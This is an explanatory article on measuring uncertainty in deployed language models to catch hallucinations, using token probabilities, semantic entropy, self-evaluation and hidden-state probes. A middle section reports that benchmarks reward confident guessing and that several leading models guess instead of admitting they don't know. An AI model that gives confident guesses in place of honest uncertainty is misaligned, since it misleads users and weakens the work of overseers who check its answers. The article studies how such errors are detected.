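# Monitoring a deployed language model for internal signs of uncertainty in high-stakes settings

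## What uncertainty inside a language model means and where it can be measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. It sometimes produces fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. In medicine, finance or law, these can do serious harm, and readers often can't tell from the wording that they are false.

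Monitoring for internal uncertainty means trying to catch wrong answers from the computation behind them. Software records numbers that the model produces on the way to its answer, and a detector turns those numbers into a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. From here on, "doubt" means a measurable signal that predicts error, not a feeling. A number measures doubt if it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

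### One question on its way through a model

One example question is "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, in grams?" The usual textbook answer is 4. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, but the steps are real.

Software first splits the question into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes one at a time. The splits don't always follow syllables or meaning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. This helps explain why some models miscount its letters. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, so the record at this stage is a list of token numbers, with no information beyond what was in the typed question.

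The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. Every layer rewrites each list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or in many papers an activation. An operator who runs the model can save all the hidden states. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per list produces 640,000 of these numbers for every token. The operator can also save the attention weights, which show how strongly each token drew on each earlier one. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition that the hidden states behind false answers and those behind factual ones occupy different regions, so a classifier can learn to separate them. A small classifier of this kind is called a probe.

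After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Say the model gives "4" a probability of 0.82, "3" 0.13, "2" 0.03, and everything else together 0.02. A log can hold the probability of the token that the model goes on to write, usually as its logarithm, the logprob. It can also hold the entropy of the distribution,

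$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is low when the probability sits on one option and high when it spreads over many. Here the entropy comes to 0.61, if "everything else" counts as one option. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 it would be 1.37, just under the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

Last comes the choice. The software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it takes the most probable, it prints "4" in both cases, and the reader sees the same character whether the model gave it 82% or 30%. The cycle then starts again for the next token, with a new distribution. Kang and colleagues write the log-probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$ as a sum over its tokens:

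$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

If "grams" follows "4" with probability 0.95, the answer "4 grams" has a probability of 0.82 × 0.95, or about 0.78.

### Three reasons for a low probability

A low probability sometimes points to a mistake, as it does when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, if the training text barely mentions a rare drug's dose, the model spreads probability over several plausible figures, most of them wrong. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Kang and colleagues tie it closely to hallucination, and more or better training data can reduce it.

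Probability also spreads when a question has several good answers. "Name a drug for high blood pressure" has dozens, and a model that divides its probability among amlodipine, lisinopril and the rest is not about to make an error. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. Differences in wording spread probability too. "4 grams", "4 g" and "4,000 mg" are the same answer, but the probability is split among them. Semantic entropy is designed to remove the effect of wording by measuring uncertainty over the meanings of several sampled answers.

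A single distribution cannot tell a lack of knowledge from a choice among good answers. In theory, a group of models trained on the same data $\mathcal{D}$ can. Write $w$ for the parameters of one model in the group. The entropy of the group's averaged prediction then splits in two:

$$H(p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(p(y \mid x, w))\right] + I(y, w \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

The expected entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part. The remainder, $I$, is the epistemic part and measures how far the models disagree. Suppose two models each give answers A and B a probability of one half. Their average prediction is also half and half, so it has the same entropy as each model's own prediction, 0.69, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose one model gives A a probability of one and the other gives B a probability of one. The average is the same as before,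 but each model's own entropy is zero, so the whole 0.69 comes from disagreement.

An operator normally has one model. Researchers approximately separate uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge from other uncertainty by training several networks, or by switching off random parts of one network on each run. The common scores based on token probabilities measure only the total. Anyone who relies on those scores to detect a lack of knowledge is assuming that it makes up most of the total. These measurements also miss confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives with high probability and repeats when asked again.

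Kang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty scores for a question alone from scores for a question paired with a particular answer. A hospital could use a question score to send hard queries to a pharmacist before the model replies. To decide whether to release a reply the model has already written, the hospital needs a score for that reply.

### Who can see which numbers

The data an operator can record depends on how it accesses the model. Many organisations use an API, which lets their software send prompts to another company's servers, and that company decides what the servers return.

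| Level of access | What the operator can record |
|---|---|
| Text only | The prompt, the answer, further answers to the same prompt, and any confidence the model states in words |
| Text with token probabilities | All of that, plus the logprob of each token in the answer and sometimes those of the runners-up |
| Hidden states | All of that, plus the hidden states at every layer, the attention weights and the full distribution at each step |

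Kang and colleagues call these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box, but *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) and *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for computing such scores, both classify token probabilities as white-box. A claim about a "white-box" method may therefore concern hidden states or only token probabilities, so it helps to check which.

Of the 35 methods that Kang and colleagues tabulate, 11 need only text, 11 need token probabilities and 13 need hidden states or other internals. These counts are slightly uncertain because the classification of some methods is debatable. For example, the survey's table lists semantic density as text-only, but the method's formula uses the probability of each sampled answer, and *UQLM* classifies it as needing token probabilities.

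Customers of the big commercial models often can't choose where to measure uncertainty. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models behind closed APIs, including GPT, return no logprobs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that many don't return hidden states either. In practice, an outside organisation can read hidden states only from an open-weight model, one whose parameters it can download and run itself. Wang and Zhang also compared 24 text-only methods on four models in four dataset settings, and no method was best in every case.

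### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers grade detectors on two properties, and a detector can have one without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, whose 80% forecasts of rain should be followed by rain about 80% of the time. Likewise, about 80% of the answers that a calibrated detector scores at 80% are right.

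AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher doubt score than a random right one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, and 0.5 is guessing while 1.0 is perfect. If two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and three right answers have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 0.7 scores higher than all three right ones, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

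Now take ten answers about drug doses, eight right and two wrong, and two detectors that each give a probability that the answer is right:

| | Score on each right answer | Score on each wrong answer | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 95% | Poor: every answer scored at 95% is wrong | 1.0 |
| Detector B | 80% | 80% | Perfect: 80% of the answers are right | 0.5 |

A hospital that trusted detector A's percentages and released every answer scored above 90% would release both wrong answers. Detector B gives an accurate overall error rate but doesn't help find the errors. Detector A's fault is much easier to fix. With enough past answers of known correctness, the hospital could rescale A's scores so that 95% became something near zero, without changing their order. Rescaling would not help detector B, because answers with the same score would still have the same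 score afterward.

Most published results are AUROCs, which measure how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues trained an outside model to judge answers from seven language models without access to their internals, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on held-out answers from the same seven models. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranks them correctly about 86% of the time, which is respectable for a method that uses only text. But AUROC does not measure whether answers scored at 90% are right 90% of the time.

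Are the model's own probabilities calibrated? After pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, they often are. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions: the pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers, made the match worse. They also explain why pretraining has this effect. The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to real text. Suppose one multiplied every probability above some threshold by a factor $s$ and renormalised. If those probabilities were too high or too low overall, some $s$ other than 1 would reduce the loss. The miscalibration $\delta$ at that threshold equals the slope:

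$$\delta = \left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}$$

Training pushes the slope towards zero, which also moves $\delta$ towards zero. This is a weaker standard than the weather forecaster's because it covers only one threshold. It also concerns the probability of a piece of text, which outside multiple choice is not the probability that a claim is true. Deployed models have also been through the later training, so their token probabilities need checking before anyone reads them as percentages of correctness.

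### Why the wording is a poor guide

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each reply was a precise date in the requested format, so only comparing them reveals that the model was guessing. In *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, a September 2026 article about the critical-care pharmacist and AI researcher Andrea Sikora, DeBonis similarly concludes that language models in health care do not admit uncertainty by default, though interventions can help.

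Some of these errors come from pretraining itself. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

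Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't teach models to print "I don't know" because the tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.1) than abstaining (0). Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score this way, and the tenth, WildBench, offers partial credit for abstaining. Developers who tune models to score well on such benchmarks end up favouring models that guess.

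Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which looks like a slip). An answer that is 60% likely to be right now has an expected score of −0.6, so abstaining is better; at 80% the expected score is 0.2, and answering pays.

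The argument rests on a proof about a test-taker's best strategy and a count of ten benchmarks, so it does not show how much of any one model's guessing comes from this cause. The explanation is still plausible, and Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models independently, reached the same diagnosis. It argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers pushes models and their developers to attempt every question, and it built a test that penalises wrong answers.

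### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of that test, covers factual questions in fields including health and law. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and non-answers.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. So a developer can build a strong model that rarely guesses, but several of the best models still guess about half the time.

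These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, so it gave fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. Argon answered 48% correctly and gave about two wrong answers per hundred. Accuracy alone can make a model look more reliable than it is. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 46, the same as Argon's. Its score implies roughly 22 wrong answers per hundred. The extra correct answers may be worth those errors in a quiz, but probably not when the questions are about drug doses.

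The test is also deliberately hard. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering the questions to challenge the strongest models, and the models answer from memory, without search tools or documents. A hospital assistant with access to the drug label should do better, so the rates are useful for comparing models but are poor forecasts of error in use. They are also based only on the models' written answers. Two models that both guess half the time could differ completely in whether they assign lower token probabilities to their guesses than to their right answers, and an operator can find this out only by measuring those probabilities.

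## Measuring doubt from token probabilities and repeated answers

The doubt scores that take the least computation use the token probabilities the model already produced while writing a single answer. Other scores require several answers to the same question, or a second question about the first answer. None of them requires the model's hidden states, and several can be computed from text alone.

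### Scores from a single answer

The probability of an answer $y$ is the product of its $L$ token probabilities. Every extra token makes the product smaller, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. The usual correction is the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)\right)$$

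In the paracetamol example, which uses invented figures, "4 grams" has a probability of 0.78 and a length-normalised probability of 0.88. Suppose the model instead writes "The maximum daily dose for a healthy adult is 4 grams.", with the same probabilities for "4" and "grams" and 0.90 for each of the other ten tokens, including the full stop. The probability of the whole answer drops to 0.27, although the probability assigned to the dose hasn't changed. The length-normalised probability is 0.90, close to the short answer's 0.88.

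However, averaging can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If the probability of "4" falls from 0.82 to 0.30, the length-normalised probability of the short answer falls from 0.88 to 0.53, but that of the full sentence falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use length normalisation but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. An operator who logs every token's logprob can avoid the problem by checking the logprob of the dose figure alone.

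Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not write. Averaged over an answer, it is

$$\bar{H}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<j}, x)\,\ln P(v \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. This needs the full distribution at every step, or at least the most likely tokens.

All these scores mix uncertainty about the fact with variation in wording. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, which construction sector refineries and power plants belong to. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector in different words, but an entropy score computed from token probabilities wrongly flagged them as unreliable.

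How useful these scores are also depends on the task and on how the operator has adapted the model. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures this with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if withholding the lowest-scored answers works no better than withholding answers at random and 1 if it works perfectly. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, average token probability scored 0.06 before fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and 0.35 after it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it stayed near zero throughout. An organisation that fine-tunes a model therefore has to retest its detector.

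### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy, the entropy over the meanings of several sampled answers, in three steps:

1. Sample answers to the same question, ten in their main tests. They draw at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's probabilities unscaled, and exclude very unlikely tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement. Given the question, "4 g" and "Four grams a day" imply each other, while "4 g" and "3 g" do not.
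3. Add up the probability in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups.

An operator without token probabilities can use the discrete version, which replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If $n_c$ of the $M$ answers fall in group $c$,

$$SE = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M} \ln \frac{n_c}{M}$$

Say a hospital samples ten answers to the paracetamol question. Six mean 4 grams, three mean 3 grams and one means 2 grams. Then

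$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers mean 4 grams, the semantic entropy is 0, however differently they put it. An entropy over the exact wordings can't separate the two cases:

| Ten sampled answers, no two worded alike | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six mean 4 g, three mean 3 g, one means 2 g | 2.30 | 0.90 |
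| All ten mean 4 g | 2.30 | 0 |

The 0.90 is a score for the question, so it stays the same whether the hospital releases "4 grams" or "2 grams". To score a particular answer, the hospital can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.6 for "4 grams" and 0.1 for "2 grams".

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. The discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers, did about as well as the full one. The models are now old and weak, but semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

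The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. It does not detect errors that the model repeats in every sample. With only ten samples, it can also miss errors that vary. A model that gives a different dose one time in ten will still produce ten matching answers about 35% of the time, and five matching answers about 59% of the time.

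Grouping can also create false signs of doubt. In answer to a question about the launch date of a television service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year, and the procedure put them in separate groups. In dosing, "4 grams" and "4 grams, in divided doses" could be split in the same way. Whoever sets up the system has to decide which differences should put answers in separate groups.

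Long answers need another step, since two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers per question and averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. This method worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

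Drawing ten samples means generating ten answers in addition to the one the user sees. Grouping them takes 18 checks of whether one answer implies another if all ten agree, and up to 90 if all ten differ. Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, said in a University of Oxford announcement that this extra computation is a small drawback where reliability matters. That seems right for a dosing question, but less clearly so for every message in a busy chat service. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy statistically with less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict it from hidden states without the extra samples.

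### Asking the model about its own answer

A model can also grade an answer it has already given. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method for this called P(True). The software shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and uses the probability of the token "(A)" as the score. Because that token represents a judgement about the whole answer, the score depends much less on the answer's wording than the probabilities of the answer's own tokens do.

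P(True) depended heavily on the details of the prompt. Without worked examples, it was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples in the prompt, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped further on short-answer tasks, but less on code and multi-step maths. Self-evaluation also improved with model size. When Farquhar and colleagues tried P(True) on their six models, with sampled answers and examples in the prompt, its average AUROC was 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, though P(True) again seemed to improve with model size.

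The simplest thing to ask a model for is its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". This needs no token probabilities. But a stated "90%" is itself generated text, and Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than how likely the answer is to be right. A variant called verbalised probability distribution asks for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with percentages that add up to 100. That makes it harder for the model to give 90% to each of two doses that can't both be right.

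### How later training changes calibration

Pretrained models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after later training than before it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer open-weight models. They used MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and took the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option.

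Their measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the $N$ predictions into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Zero is perfect. The table compares each pretrained model with the version tuned to follow instructions, used in its normal chat format.

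| Model | Accuracy, pretrained → tuned | Calibration error in points, pretrained → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points, 13.1 from the tuning and 2.7 from the chat format. The larger model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one afterward, but calibration error roughly doubled even in the best of the six. The developers of the strongest closed models don't release pretrained versions, so outsiders can't repeat this test on those models.

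Asking the models for their confidence did not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options in turn. For the tuned models in chat format, the calibration error averaged 29 points with P(True) and 61 points with a stated percentage. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that stated 86% for every option would also have an error of 61 points. Rating every option is a harsh test, because deployed systems usually ask only about the answer the model chose. This difference may partly explain why the results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found in 2023 that tuned models' stated confidences were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

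Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an identical answer from the model's turn in the conversation to the user's turn, P(True) fell by 16 points on average and the stated percentage fell by 18 points. Calibration improved in nearly every case. An operator can apply this without retraining by asking for the confidence in a new message that presents the answer as the user's.

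The same pattern appears when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. In more than 650 experiments, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while many tuned models were overconfident.

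Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration by applying Kalai and colleagues' kind of training-loss argument to the meanings of answers. If the majority answer were right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of the samples agree, shifting some probability away from it would lower the loss. Pretraining should produce that improvement if it is easy to learn, which it is only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers would divide. Reinforcement learning (training on rewards) has a different objective, so the argument gives no reason to expect good calibration there. In one comparison that fits the theory well, a Mistral model remained fairly well calibrated after training on example conversations, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. It became badly calibrated after preference training, which uses a different kind of loss to make the model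 favour the better-rated of two answers.

Other evidence suggests that training on example conversations also does some damage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how closely models' samples match a target distribution. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every training stage, the distance from the target (on a scale from 0 to 1) grew from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after example conversations, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This measures the spread of samples, not whether answers are right. But semantic entropy relies on that spread, so it will underestimate uncertainty when a model's samples bunch together more than they should.

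*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that many measures became less calibrated after instruction tuning, but that some improved on open-ended questions. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored one tuned model's calibration on three tests by dividing its logits by 2.5 before the softmax. With two options, this turns a probability of 95% into 76% without changing the options' order. They cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single divisor can correct. Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing, and *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state a calibrated confidence both before and after they reason.

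### The 2026 comparison of text-only methods

Wang and Zhang tested these methods on more recent models in a setting where an operator can see only text. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. The questions came from three open-ended datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA) and one multiple-choice dataset (TruthfulQA). They used 50 questions from each dataset for tuning and another 500 for testing. Methods that rely on repeated answers used five samples per question, and GPT-5.1 judged the open-ended answers against reference answers.

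The table gives averages over the four models and the three open-ended datasets:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, asked once | 0.72 | 23 |
| Stated percentage, averaged over five samples | 0.81 | 12 |
| Confidence in words, asked once | 0.70 | 25 |
| Percentages over several candidates, asked once | 0.77 | 14 |
| Percentages over several candidates, five samples | 0.83 | 9 |
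| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 16 |
| SelfCheckGPT: how far other samples contradict the answer | 0.78 | 15 |
| SteerConf: confidence under cautious and confident prompts | 0.83 | 16 |

Sampling repeated answers helped even when the signal was a number the model stated. Asking for percentages over several candidate answers in a single call did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, so an operator on a tight budget might start with that method. The top two AUROCs are practically equal. The calibration figures for semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT deserve less weight because Wang and Zhang first had to convert the methods' raw scores into probabilities.

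The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5-mini was right 62% of the time and its stated percentages had a calibration error of 12 points. The small Qwen3 model was right 26% of the time with an error of 64 points, which implies that its stated confidence averaged roughly 90%. Wang and Zhang note that stronger models may look better calibrated largely because they are right more often, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

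On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.69. The dataset is built around popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every sample. The best method there, at 0.86, has the model argue for each option before assigning percentages. None of the four datasets is a medical or financial test. Even at an AUROC of 0.83, the score rates the wrong answer as more certain than the right one in about one in six pairs.

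### Token probabilities after long visible reasoning

Many current models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and this changes what the answer's token probabilities measure. They now depend on the reasoning $r$ that the model has just written. The probability of an answer to the question itself is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid r, x)$$

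A log of one exchange records only the last factor, for one $r$. Suppose that in ten runs the reasoning concludes 4 grams six times, 3 grams three times and 2 grams once, and that each run then copies its conclusion with probability 0.99. The logs show 0.99 beside every answer, including "2 grams". The model's uncertainty appears in how the reasoning varies between runs, which the token probabilities of the final answer don't reflect.

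*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each step of a model's reasoning on maths problems. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, this probability mostly stayed near its level without any reasoning, then jumped close to its final level. Across the datasets tested, gpt-oss-20b settled on its answer after 43–68% of the reasoning tokens, and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it after only 13–23%. A high final probability therefore mainly shows that the model has settled on an answer, which may be wrong.

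An operator could instead score the reasoning, which contains some signal. *PiCSAR* (2025) found higher accuracy when a larger share of the reasoning sentences pushed the probability of the answer to a peak. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that two measures of token confidence both spiked where the final answer first appeared, but disagreed elsewhere. Part of a score's apparent success may be due to the length of the reasoning. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) cites evidence that shorter reasoning is more often correct, so a confidence score that tracks length would predict errors without measuring doubt about any particular step. Tests of such a score should therefore compare it with a plain token count.

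Repeating the whole run and comparing the final answers avoids the copying problem, but uses more tokens as the reasoning gets longer. At 3,000 tokens per run, ten runs take 30,000 tokens to score an answer that may be two tokens long. The share of runs that agree on an answer also needs checking against known answers. When Nakkiran and colleagues let pretrained models reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though often only a weak plurality of runs gave it, so agreement understated accuracy. Tuned models were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

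## Experiments with classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe avoids most of the computation needed to sample extra answers because it uses hidden states that the model already computes while writing a single one. But it needs training first, usually on answers labeled right or wrong.

### How to build a probe

A hospital that runs its own open-weight model could build a probe for dosing answers in five steps:

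1. Put a few thousand dosing questions to the model and keep the answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong. A pharmacist can do this, or a second language model with an answer key.
3. Save the hidden state at one layer and one token of each answer, such as the last token.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability.
5. Test the result on questions that played no part in the fitting.

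The probe's formula is

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting chooses the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that minimise the average of

$$-\,y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

over the training answers, with $y = 1$ for a wrong answer and $y = 0$ for a right one. The penalty is large when the probe gives a wrong answer a low probability of error.

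Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and the fitting had produced weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1. The sum is 2 × 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.9, and σ(0.9) is 0.71, so the probe's estimated chance of error is 71%. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is still fast. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that it takes under half a millisecond once the model has computed the hidden states.

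The test in step 5 can be misleading if the test set contains other answers to the training questions, because a probe can then score well by recognising the question. All the answers to one question should therefore be on the same side of the train/test split.

### What a working probe has found

A high AUROC on held-out answers means the hidden states contain information that predicts errors on similar questions. If the probe is linear, as in the formula above, a weighted sum is enough to extract that information. A probe with several layers can be more accurate, but *Grounding Probes* points out that it may compute the answer itself instead of extracting something the model had already computed. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical errors, uses a linear probe for this reason.

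A good score doesn't establish that the model uses this information, or that the probe measures doubt in particular. A probe learns to detect whatever separates the labels in its training data. For example, one early probe on biomedical questions reached very high AUROCs even at the first few layers, and the researchers suspected that it was mostly detecting yes–no questions. If a hospital's model often gets children's doses wrong, a probe trained on its hidden states might mainly detect questions about children. That would help decide which questions need a pharmacist, but it wouldn't distinguish a right paediatric dose from a wrong one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true.

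Very large advantages over other methods also deserve some suspicion. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But the sampling methods scored between 0.43 and 0.54, which is close to chance, while semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. One possible cause of such a gap is a dataset with prewritten wrong answers, which may differ in style from the right ones, so that a probe can learn the style. *PARALLAX* (2026) tries to separate real detection from such effects of benchmark design.

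### From true statements to semantic entropy

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. On test sets that were half true and half false, its accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The title overstates the result, since the experiment did not measure intent to deceive.

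*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) retested the classifier on refined statements with the open-weight model Llama 2 7B, and its examples include some confident mistakes. After training on every topic except chemical elements, the classifier gave a truth score of only 0.11 to a true sentence about mercury being liquid at room temperature, and 0.998 to a false statement in the same test.

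In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues replaced the correctness labels with labels that need no answer key. For each question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the threshold that made the scores within each group most alike, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The trained probe estimates from a single pass whether ten sampled answers would disagree. A hospital could train such a probe on past questions whose correct answers nobody has checked.

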